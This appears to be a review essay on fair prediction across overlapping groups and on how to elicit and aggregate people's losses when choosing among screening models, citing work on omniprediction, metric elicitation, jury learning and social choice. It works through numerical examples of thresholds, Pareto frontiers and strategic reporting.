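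A developer correcting an existing, miscalibrated tool faces a smaller version of the same problem, because a correction that suits one loss may not suit another. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that an old method called pool adjacent violators produces one correction for many losses. The method replaces each score with the observed rate of illness at that score, and merges neighbouring scores whenever the higher score has the lower rate. This keeps patients in the same order apart from ties, so it can't repair a tool that ranks them badly. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends omniprediction to tasks with more than two possible outcomes, although several convenient properties of the two-outcome case no longer hold.

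### One predictor for every group

An omnipredictor does well on average over the population, which can still mean doing badly on a small group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study a stronger aim. They want a single predictor h for which

R_g(h) ≤ R_g(c) + ε

for every group g and every model c in the comparison class. In other words, every group's excess loss is at most ε. ("Agnostic" means that the guarantee doesn't assume any model in the class is accurate.)

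None of M1, M2 and M3 comes close to this, since each leaves some group with an excess loss of at least 2. The aim is achievable because h doesn't have to be one of the comparison models. If the groups don't overlap and the tool has data on who belongs to which, h can use the best model for A on A's members, the best for B on B's, and so on. The difficulty arises when groups overlap, because their best models may give different predictions for the people they share.

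Whether a good h always exists depends on the loss. Rothblum and Yona call a loss f-proper if the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and probability of the outcome. For squared loss the best prediction is the probability itself, and for zero-one loss it is 1 if the probability is at least one half and 0 otherwise. If the loss is f-proper, giving each person their best prediction minimises every group's loss at once, however the groups overlap.

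Some common measures don't have this property. One is the average of two error rates, the share of healthy people the tool flags and the share of ill people it misses. By this measure, a group's loss is lowest when the tool flags everyone whose probability of illness is at least the group's overall rate. Somebody with a 30% probability may belong to both an age group with a rate of 20% and an ethnic group with a rate of 40%. Flagging this person lowers the age group's loss but raises the ethnic group's.

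Rothblum and Yona prove that being f-proper is also necessary, as long as the loss always has a unique best prediction for each individual. This is because the groups could include every individual separately as well as the whole population. If the best predictions for each individual don't minimise the loss of the whole population, no predictor can satisfy all these groups.

They also show that for such losses, the sample size needed grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of groups and models, provided that sample averages reliably approximate population averages. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) later gives bounds that grow with the logarithm of the product of these two numbers. With 1,000 models, going from 10 groups to 1,000 therefore raises the required sample size by about half.

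Group size matters much more. Balakrishnan and colleagues allow an error of ε/√P_g for a group that makes up a share P_g of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, this is ten times ε, and reducing it to ε would take about 100 times as much data. Training only on that group's members would give roughly the same rate. The theory therefore guarantees that a small group loses little by sharing a predictor, but not that data from other groups will make up for the lack of its own. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) finds a further trade-off between how simple its predictors are and how accurate they are for each group.

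### When the groups have different losses

Rothblum and Yona use the same loss for every group. If the groups don't overlap, using different losses causes no difficulty, because the developer can define one loss that also depends on the patient's group. The best decision for each patient still depends only on that patient.

The guarantee fails for decisions when groups overlap. For a patient with a probability of 0.3 who belongs to both A and C, flagging has the lower expected loss under A's loss function, but not flagging has the lower expected loss under C's. When many patients are in this position, no single set of decisions can be nearly optimal for both groups.

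The guarantee still holds if the tool publishes probabilities and each group's decision-maker applies their own loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor with a suitable form of multicalibration is an omnipredictor within every listed group as well as overall, though their error bound is proportional to 1/P_g. Balakrishnan and colleagues improve this to 1/√P_g and call the result panprediction. Their intended users include an intensive-care doctor and an actuary, who consult the same predictions about overlapping sets of patients but care about different errors.

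Their proof starts from an imaginary world in which the predicted probabilities are true. In that world, every user's best response to the predictions is at least as good as any comparison model. Two conditions, one for the users' decisions and one for the comparison models, then ensure that the losses are almost the same in the real world. Both conditions follow from a weaker requirement than full calibration. The average prediction must be close to the actual rate of illness among members of a group whose predictions are below one cut-off and for whom a comparison model's output is below another. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of losses. Noarov and Roth later showed that panprediction, too, can reach the best rate without random predictions.

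The developer must still list the groups and comparison models before training. People outside the listed groups have no guarantee, and a group with unusual needs may want a comparison with models that aren't on the list.

### Separate models and separate thresholds

Training a separate model for each group is the simplest way to avoid a compromise. But if the groups differ only in how they weigh errors, one model with three thresholds is enough, and splitting the data loses the information that C's patients provide about A's probabilities. Separate models, or one model that takes group membership into account, are more useful when the same symptoms imply different probabilities in different groups.

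Separate thresholds work well only if the probabilities are right within each group, and overall calibration doesn't ensure this. For example, the tool might give a probability of 0.15 to equal numbers of patients from A and C, when 5% of those from A and 25% of those from C are ill. The probability is correct on average, but A flags its patients at an expected loss of 0.95 each, when the expected loss from not flagging them would be 0.45.

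Developers can check calibration within groups only if they know who belongs to each group. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) considers groups that developers have to infer from patterns in the data. The obvious method is to identify the groups first and then make predictions for each. The paper instead presents a method whose predictions are calibrated for every plausible way of dividing the population. Over T predictions, its total calibration error within groups grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the obvious method. If constant factors are equal, that is about 100 against 460 after 10,000 predictions. The new method also works when the groups are too similar to tell apart reliably. However, it assumes that group membership adds nothing to the prediction once a person's features are known, so it doesn't cover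 groups in which the same symptoms mean different things.

Separate thresholds may be unlawful. If the law also forbids using group membership to make the prediction, the tool may have to give A and C the same blended figure of 0.15. Even where different treatment is legal, people may not want it. With separate thresholds, a patient from A with a 60% chance of being ill gets further tests and a patient from C with the same chance doesn't. The patient from C might see this as worse care, whatever most of C's members prefer.

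Letting each patient choose a threshold avoids part of this problem, because patients with the same risk receive different decisions only if they chose different thresholds. It is also consistent with the UK survey's finding that demographic characteristics did not consistently predict people's views on screening. It is less suitable for patients who have no settled view or can't easily express one.

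### When everybody must share one decision

Some decisions can't vary between groups. A health service may have to set one national threshold, and one person's result can affect others, as when an infected person goes to work in a nursing home. In these cases, everybody can use good probabilities to see what each option would lead to, but somebody still has to choose one.

A developer can leave that choice to a decision-maker by presenting the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal options. In the example with 400 patients per group, a shared threshold can produce five different results. Flagging everybody gives losses of 215, 215 and 860, which is worse for all three groups than a threshold of 0.1. Flagging nobody gives losses of 1,665, 185 and 185, which is worse for all three than a threshold of 0.8. The frontier consists of the remaining thresholds, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, each of which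 is best for one group.

The frontier is easier to judge in errors than in losses. For every 400 patients, moving from 0.1 to 0.5 avoids 70 false alarms but misses 30 more cases, or about 2.3 false alarms avoided per extra missed case. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids 40 false alarms but misses 60 more cases, or about 0.7 per extra missed case. A decision-maker who considers a missed case as bad as five false alarms should choose 0.1, and one who considers the two errors equally bad should choose 0.5.

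Presenting the options this way lets the decision-maker consider matters the loss functions leave out, such as a shortage of staff for further tests. Doing so becomes harder with many groups, because the frontier may contain thousands of models and somebody has to select a few to show. If the developer finds these models by varying the weights in a weighted sum, he or she may miss some good compromises.

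The frontier also provides no way to compare losses between groups. In the table, the threshold of 0.5 has the lowest total loss, but if C's losses were stated in units a tenth as large, 0.8 would have the lowest total.

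## Who is represented and how their losses are elicited

To choose a point on the Pareto frontier, a decision-maker needs a list of groups and an estimate of each group's losses. Either can determine the result before anyone discusses aggregators. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of a system that follows society's views into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the designers find out what those views are), and aggregation (how they combine them). Social choice theory has traditionally concentrated on aggregation.

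Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the system. A vote on who may vote needs an initial list of voters, and women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

### Who counts, and as how many groups

With equal weights, counting C as two groups gives M3 the lowest sum instead of M1. The sums become 21 for M1, 24 for M2 and 20 for M3. Merging A and B into one group, with average losses of 1.5, 6 and 3, also gives M3 the lowest sum, with totals of 10.5, 12 and 10. Neither change alters anyone's losses. Baum compares such effects to the drawing of electoral districts, where moving a boundary can change who wins even if every vote stays the same.

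Weighting groups by size prevents this, but the developer still has to decide who belongs to the population. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may prefer to travel fast, while everybody else would benefit from lower energy use and less pollution. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. The screening tool can also affect people outside groups A, B and C, because a false alarm uses up an appointment for further tests and makes someone else wait longer. If the developer leaves such people out, they will underestimate the harm of false alarms.

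Some of the people affected can't report their losses. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future patients don't exist yet. Baum thinks parents will often protect their children's interests, but that future generations are at greater risk because people tend to care less about the distant future. A developer who wants to include them must appoint someone to speak for them, which is another decision about standing.

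### Why measurements of the same preference disagree

Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the studies' methods.

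A person's behaviour can also contradict what they say. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would go fast, but one that followed her questionnaire answers would save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could defend either as a measure of her real view, so picking one partly chooses her preference for her. Similarly, if one method made C's losses look more than 1.5 times as large as another did, the screening model with the lowest summed loss would change from M1 to M3.

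Some writers propose measuring what people would want after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that people should not have children. The objection is weak because it relies on one unusual case and on Baum's own judgement that reflection made Benatar's views worse. A modest version of the proposal seems sensible for screening, where a developer can explain what a biopsy involves before asking how bad an unnecessary one would be.

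### Asking people about errors

The most direct method is to ask people how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and put the answer into the threshold formula. This assumes that they know the ratio and can state it.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people aged 25 to 28 which error was worse and by how much. All ten could answer the first question, but none could answer the second with full confidence. Other people refuse to make any trade-off, as some patients in the bowel-screening study did. Baum notes that many people hold such "protected" values. Anyone using a weighted sum must then either treat the loss as infinite, which overrules everybody else, or give it a finite value that those people reject.

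People may find it easier to compare two finished models. *Metric elicitation*, a method that *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced, infers a loss function from such comparisons. Ali and colleagues built the first working version and tried it on the same ten people:

1. They trained a simple model on half of a dataset of 699 breast tumours, so that it gave each patient a probability of cancer.
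2. They applied many different thresholds to the other half. Each threshold produced its own numbers of missed cancers and false alarms per 100 patients.
3. The participant saw the results of two thresholds side by side and picked the better one.
4. After four such questions about five evenly spaced thresholds, the program kept the half of the range that seemed to contain the participant's favourite. It repeated this until the range was narrower than 0.05.

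The search starts from the full range of 0 to 1 and takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. It assumes that the participant answers consistently and that their loss is a fixed weighted sum of the two errors.

The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. Two participants treated a missed cancer as about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, six put the ratio at 6 or 7, and one put it below 2. Ali and colleagues then showed each participant 15 random pairs of results and checked whether the inferred loss function predicted their choices. It did in 73% to 100% of cases, averaging 91%.

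That figure is hard to interpret without a simpler method to compare it with, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Many random pairs may have been easy, and a crude rule such as always picking the option that misses fewer cancers might have predicted most of the choices too. Pairs close to a participant's inferred threshold would have been a harder test. The participants were young graduates, not patients, and they said a description of how each error affects people would have helped them. Even a perfect version of the method would find only the ratio between a group's losses from the two kinds of error, not how that group's unit of loss compares with another group's.

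### Inferring losses from past decisions

A developer can infer people's losses from their past choices instead of asking them questions. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, which describes work at Amazon, considers inferring a shared loss function from past decisions to launch or withdraw business policies. There may be no loss function that fits all the decisions, and the method also repeats past mistakes. If managers have made only bad decisions, the inferred loss function will lead to more of them.

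Amazon's researchers discuss two alternatives. A manager can state a trade-off, for example that $1 of extra revenue justifies $100 of investment, but other managers may disagree. Or analysts can predict the trade-off, such as by estimating how much revenue faster delivery would bring in. Often nobody can check the prediction, even though it looks more objective than a manager's judgment.

Applying the framework to real supply-chain experiments showed when the choice of loss function matters. One policy made both measures worse, so no reasonable trade-off supported launching it. Another was worth launching if the company was willing to invest at least 100 units for each unit of improvement in customer experience. If it was willing to invest less, the decision depended on how much it valued that improvement. Managers who disagree about the loss function therefore need to settle their dispute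 only for the second policy.

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues try to infer the aggregator itself from an official's choices between pairs of options. They suppose that an analyst knows how much each option benefits each person. The analyst assumes that the official ranks options by a weighted power mean of these benefits, and looks for the power and weights that best fit the choices. The number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if the analyst already knows the weights, but faster than the number of people if not.

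Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from a charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had used pairwise comparisons to model the preferences of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, over features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues then simulated an official's decisions by picking a power and a set of weights and generating noisy decisions from them, and checked whether the method could recover the power and weights. It did better with more data and less noise, though its estimates of the power varied more when it was given only choices rather than a numerical score for each option. The experiment shows that the method works when an official follows a power mean, but it didn't test whether real officials do.

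A few decisions reveal little about how a developer combines the groups' losses. One developer might release M3 because they give the groups equal weight and use a power mean with p = 2, out of concern for the worst-served group. Another might release it because C makes up 60% of the population and M3 has the lowest average loss per person. Only their choices between other models could distinguish the two developers.

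Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, suggests a different use for the weights implied by a society's policies, which is to measure whose interests have power. If a developer releases M1 and gives A and B equal weights, a weighted sum can explain the choice only if C's weight is at most 1.5 times theirs. Training a system on weights inferred this way would copy the existing distribution of power, fair or not.

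### Deliberation

In deliberation, people learn about a problem and discuss it before they vote or give ratings. The method assumes that discussion improves their views. Baum is sceptical of this because groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and because much of the best moral philosophy has come from people working largely alone.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) expect deliberation to be necessary because most of the people an AI system affects are not experts. They think collective constitutional AI, in which public input determines the written principles used to train a chatbot, lacks formal guarantees about how it combines people's contributions.

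Nasipuri's data came from an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation that produced rankings of written statements. Such rankings show which position people favour, but not how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a missed cancer. Deliberation therefore seems more useful as preparation for the other methods than as a replacement. Ali's participants, for example, wanted to know more about how each error affects people, and could have discussed this before comparing models.

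### Juries of modelled annotators

A developer who already has labels from many different people may want to change whose labels count. Typically, several people label each example and the developer treats the majority's label as correct. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out how much disagreement this hides. The AUC of one classifier of toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation took the minority's labels into account.

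Their alternative has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate any comment.
2. Let the developer allocate the seats on a jury, for example to six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
3. Draw many juries that fit this description, predict every juror's rating, and use the median of the juries' average ratings.

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

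Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. Non-white people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

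This approach shows who has standing and lets a developer change it without collecting new data. But the moderators allocated the seats without input from the groups concerned. The ratio of 31.5 suggests that the dataset included very few non-binary annotators, so the same few people may represent the whole group on many juries. There is also no independent standard for which comments are toxic, so the study can't show whether the 14% of changed classifications were improvements.

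### Asking people about the objective

People may also have views on how a developer should combine losses. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let participants report how much they dislike inequality as well as what they want for themselves. In terms of losses, each group's total is its own loss, plus a times the average gap between it and the other groups. (The full model allows a different number for being worse off than others and for being better off.)

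If all three groups have the same a, the sums are 12 + 16a for M1, 18 for M2 and 13 + 8a for M3. M3 replaces M1 as the model with the lowest sum once a exceeds 1/8, and the groups' own losses then add up to 13 instead of 12.

Shirali and colleagues study how to divide goods among people with a fairly mild dislike of inequality. They prove that taking this dislike into account reduces total welfare, as ordinarily measured, by a proportion that depends on the strength of the dislike but not on the number of people. A single individual's sacrifice can, however, grow with the number of people. The work is theoretical and involves no participants. Counting people's views about how others fare also gives each group some influence over how the developer treats the other groups. This influence may seem much less attractive when people dislike a particular group than when they dislike inequality.

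### How averaging can override a minority

In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would kill somebody. Researchers later proposed turning each person's answers into a list of weights for features of the options, such as the ages of the people at risk. They would then average the lists, and the car would choose whichever option scored higher under the averaged weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse how this averaging affects a minority.

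The analysis assumes that there are two groups and that everyone in a group has the same list of weights. Each list is an arrow of length 1, so only its direction matters, and the options are spread evenly in all directions. The average of everyone's arrows points between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

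Suppose the minority makes up 30% of the population. If the groups' arrows are at right angles, the average lies about 23° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputed cases. If the arrows are 150° apart, the average lies about 19° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 12.5% of them. A minority therefore wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

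Averaging does even worse if people report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group would gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, there is no stable outcome. With a 30% minority, there is none once the arrows are about 155° or more apart.

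Real groups are less uniform than these theorems assume, and a minority with allies on some questions could do better than the theorems suggest. Feffer and colleagues say that variation within groups wouldn't remove the problem, but they don't calculate how much that variation would matter. Because the arrows have a fixed length, a minority also can't gain influence by caring more. Removing that limit would make this possible, but it would also let everybody claim to care more.

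### Exaggeration, medians and lotteries

The same incentive exists when a developer adds up reported losses. Suppose each group may report any loss from 0 to 10 for each model. Honest reports give sums of 12 for M1, 18 for M2 and 13 for M3, so M1 wins. If C instead reports 10 for M1, 0 for M2 and 10 for M3, the sums become 13, 12 and 16, and C gets its favourite, M2. A and B can respond by each reporting 0 for M1 and 10 for the others. The sums are then 10, 20 and 30, so M1 wins again and M3, a close second under honest reporting, comes last. The sum has become a majority vote, because the reports now show only which model each group likes best.

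Using the median removes the incentive to misreport when the groups are choosing a single number. Suppose that 40% of patients want a threshold of 0.1 and 60% want 0.5. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.34, but the minority can lower it by reporting 0, and the majority can then raise it to 0.5 by reporting about 0.83. The median of the honest reports is already 0.5, and no patient gains by lying.

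The drawback of the median is that a minority of 40% has no more influence on it than a minority of 1%. Choosing the median therefore rules out the compromise that the average would produce if people were honest. If people exaggerate as much as they can, the average doesn't produce that compromise either, at least in this example. A minority still keeps some influence over the average when the majority wants an extreme value. For example, a majority that wanted 0.8 could raise the average only to 0.6, even by reporting 1. Feffer and colleagues find the same drawback when the developer takes the median of each feature's weight, since the majority then wins every dispute even if everybody is honest.

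Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences, and a minority's chance of deciding the outcome equals its share of the population. Critics object that the method leaves too much to chance for important decisions.

The lottery can also be worse for every group than an available compromise. If A and B each make up 20% of the population and C makes up 60%, the lottery selects M1 with 40% probability and M2 with 60%. The expected losses are 4.0 for A, 4.4 for B and 7.2 for C. M3 has losses of 3, 3 and 7, so all three groups would prefer it to the lottery. Feffer and colleagues quote the economist Richard Zeckhauser's theorem that no voting system relying on self-interested votes can guarantee an outcome that is both Pareto-optimal and non-dictatorial.

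### Whether aggregation avoids moral commitments

Baum discusses three reasons for developers to let society make ethical choices: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, developers may not want to make these choices themselves, and a crowd may be wiser than an individual. He points out that the third reason needs an independent standard of a wise decision, which the crowd's own views can't supply.

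Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices somewhere else, often where they are harder to see. (Seth Baum, who wrote the 2020 paper, is a different person.) Their example is a content-moderation system deciding whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child, now a living adult, and is also an important historical record.

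Somebody has to decide which of these facts matter, how much each counts, and what makes an option permissible. Suppose removing the picture scores 3 points and leaving it up scores 4. If any positive score is enough, both options are permissible. If preserving history overrides everything else, only leaving it up is permissible. The developer could ask the public instead, but would still have to choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

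The argument refutes the claim that aggregation is neutral. Seth Baum thinks it also strengthens the case for building in an ethical view chosen in advance, but this is less convincing. By his own account, a developer who does that faces similar questions about whose interests count. Patients who disagree about M1, M2 and M3 may also be able to agree on a procedure for choosing between them, and they can object to the procedure before they know the outcome. The developer still makes a moral choice, but more people may be able to accept it.

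### Democratic control of objectives

Kasy argues that the people affected should make these choices. An AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people have conflicting ones, so almost any system creates winners and losers. Private companies mainly maximise profit, and he doubts that their managers' ethics can change much when the two conflict. He therefore wants democratic control over the objectives of AI systems, and over the data and computing power needed to pursue them. He also values self-determination for its own sake. He wants democratic control to operate at many levels of society, not only through national elections.

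One objection is that democratic control also needs an aggregator. A majority vote between groups A, B and C would still select M1, the worst model for C. Giving more say to those most affected might help, but somebody would have to decide who they are.

Kasy also writes that companies bound by profit are structurally incapable of choices that broadly improve welfare. This seems too strong, since he says that regulation, strikes and consumer boycotts can align profit more closely with social welfare. For example, a health service could require any screening tool it buys to meet a publicly chosen threshold, without controlling the company's data or computers. Kasy would probably reply that minimal rules prevent only the worst harms.

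A more basic disagreement is about his framework, which judges a policy by its effects on people's welfare. He acknowledges that this excludes the libertarian view that any outcome of voluntary exchange is just. Someone with that view could say that a model's owner may choose its objective.

### Collective decisions at each stage of development

Bachmann and colleagues propose a more technical kind of control. They match the main decisions in developing an AI system to problems that social choice theorists have already studied.

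| Decision | What people would choose | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow the system | Measures it must pass, and the minimum standard for each | Voting for a set of measures, medians for the standards |
| Training data | The share of each type of data | Rules for dividing a fixed total |
| Labels | One label per example, or a distribution of labels | Voting rules, possibly weighted by each annotator's reliability |
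| Architecture and training objective | One of several workable options | Voting for a single winner, or group vetoes |
| Principles for fine-tuning | A short list of values | Voting for a set |

They also treat the finished system as a voting rule that takes a request and the stakeholders' stated preferences and produces an output. A tester can then count how often a stakeholder would have got a better output by staying silent. This count could be useful in an audit even if nobody voted during development.

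Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework, but they do not test it empirically or specify who the stakeholders are. They recognise that developers could use technical requirements as a reason to ignore public opinion.

Voting separately on each measure can produce requirements that no system can meet. Suppose a screening tool can meet strict standards on any two of three measures (missed cases, false alarms and cost), but not on all three. Group A wants strict standards for missed cases and false alarms, B for missed cases and cost, and C for false alarms and cost. A tool could satisfy any one group, but two of the three groups want a strict standard on each measure, so the median is strict on all three and no tool can pass. Bachmann and colleagues describe choosing measures and standards together as an open problem.

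Few patients would have time to take part in so many decisions, so those with the most time and expertise could dominate. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical questions. Group C would then depend on whoever claimed to speak for it, and its members might disagree about who should.
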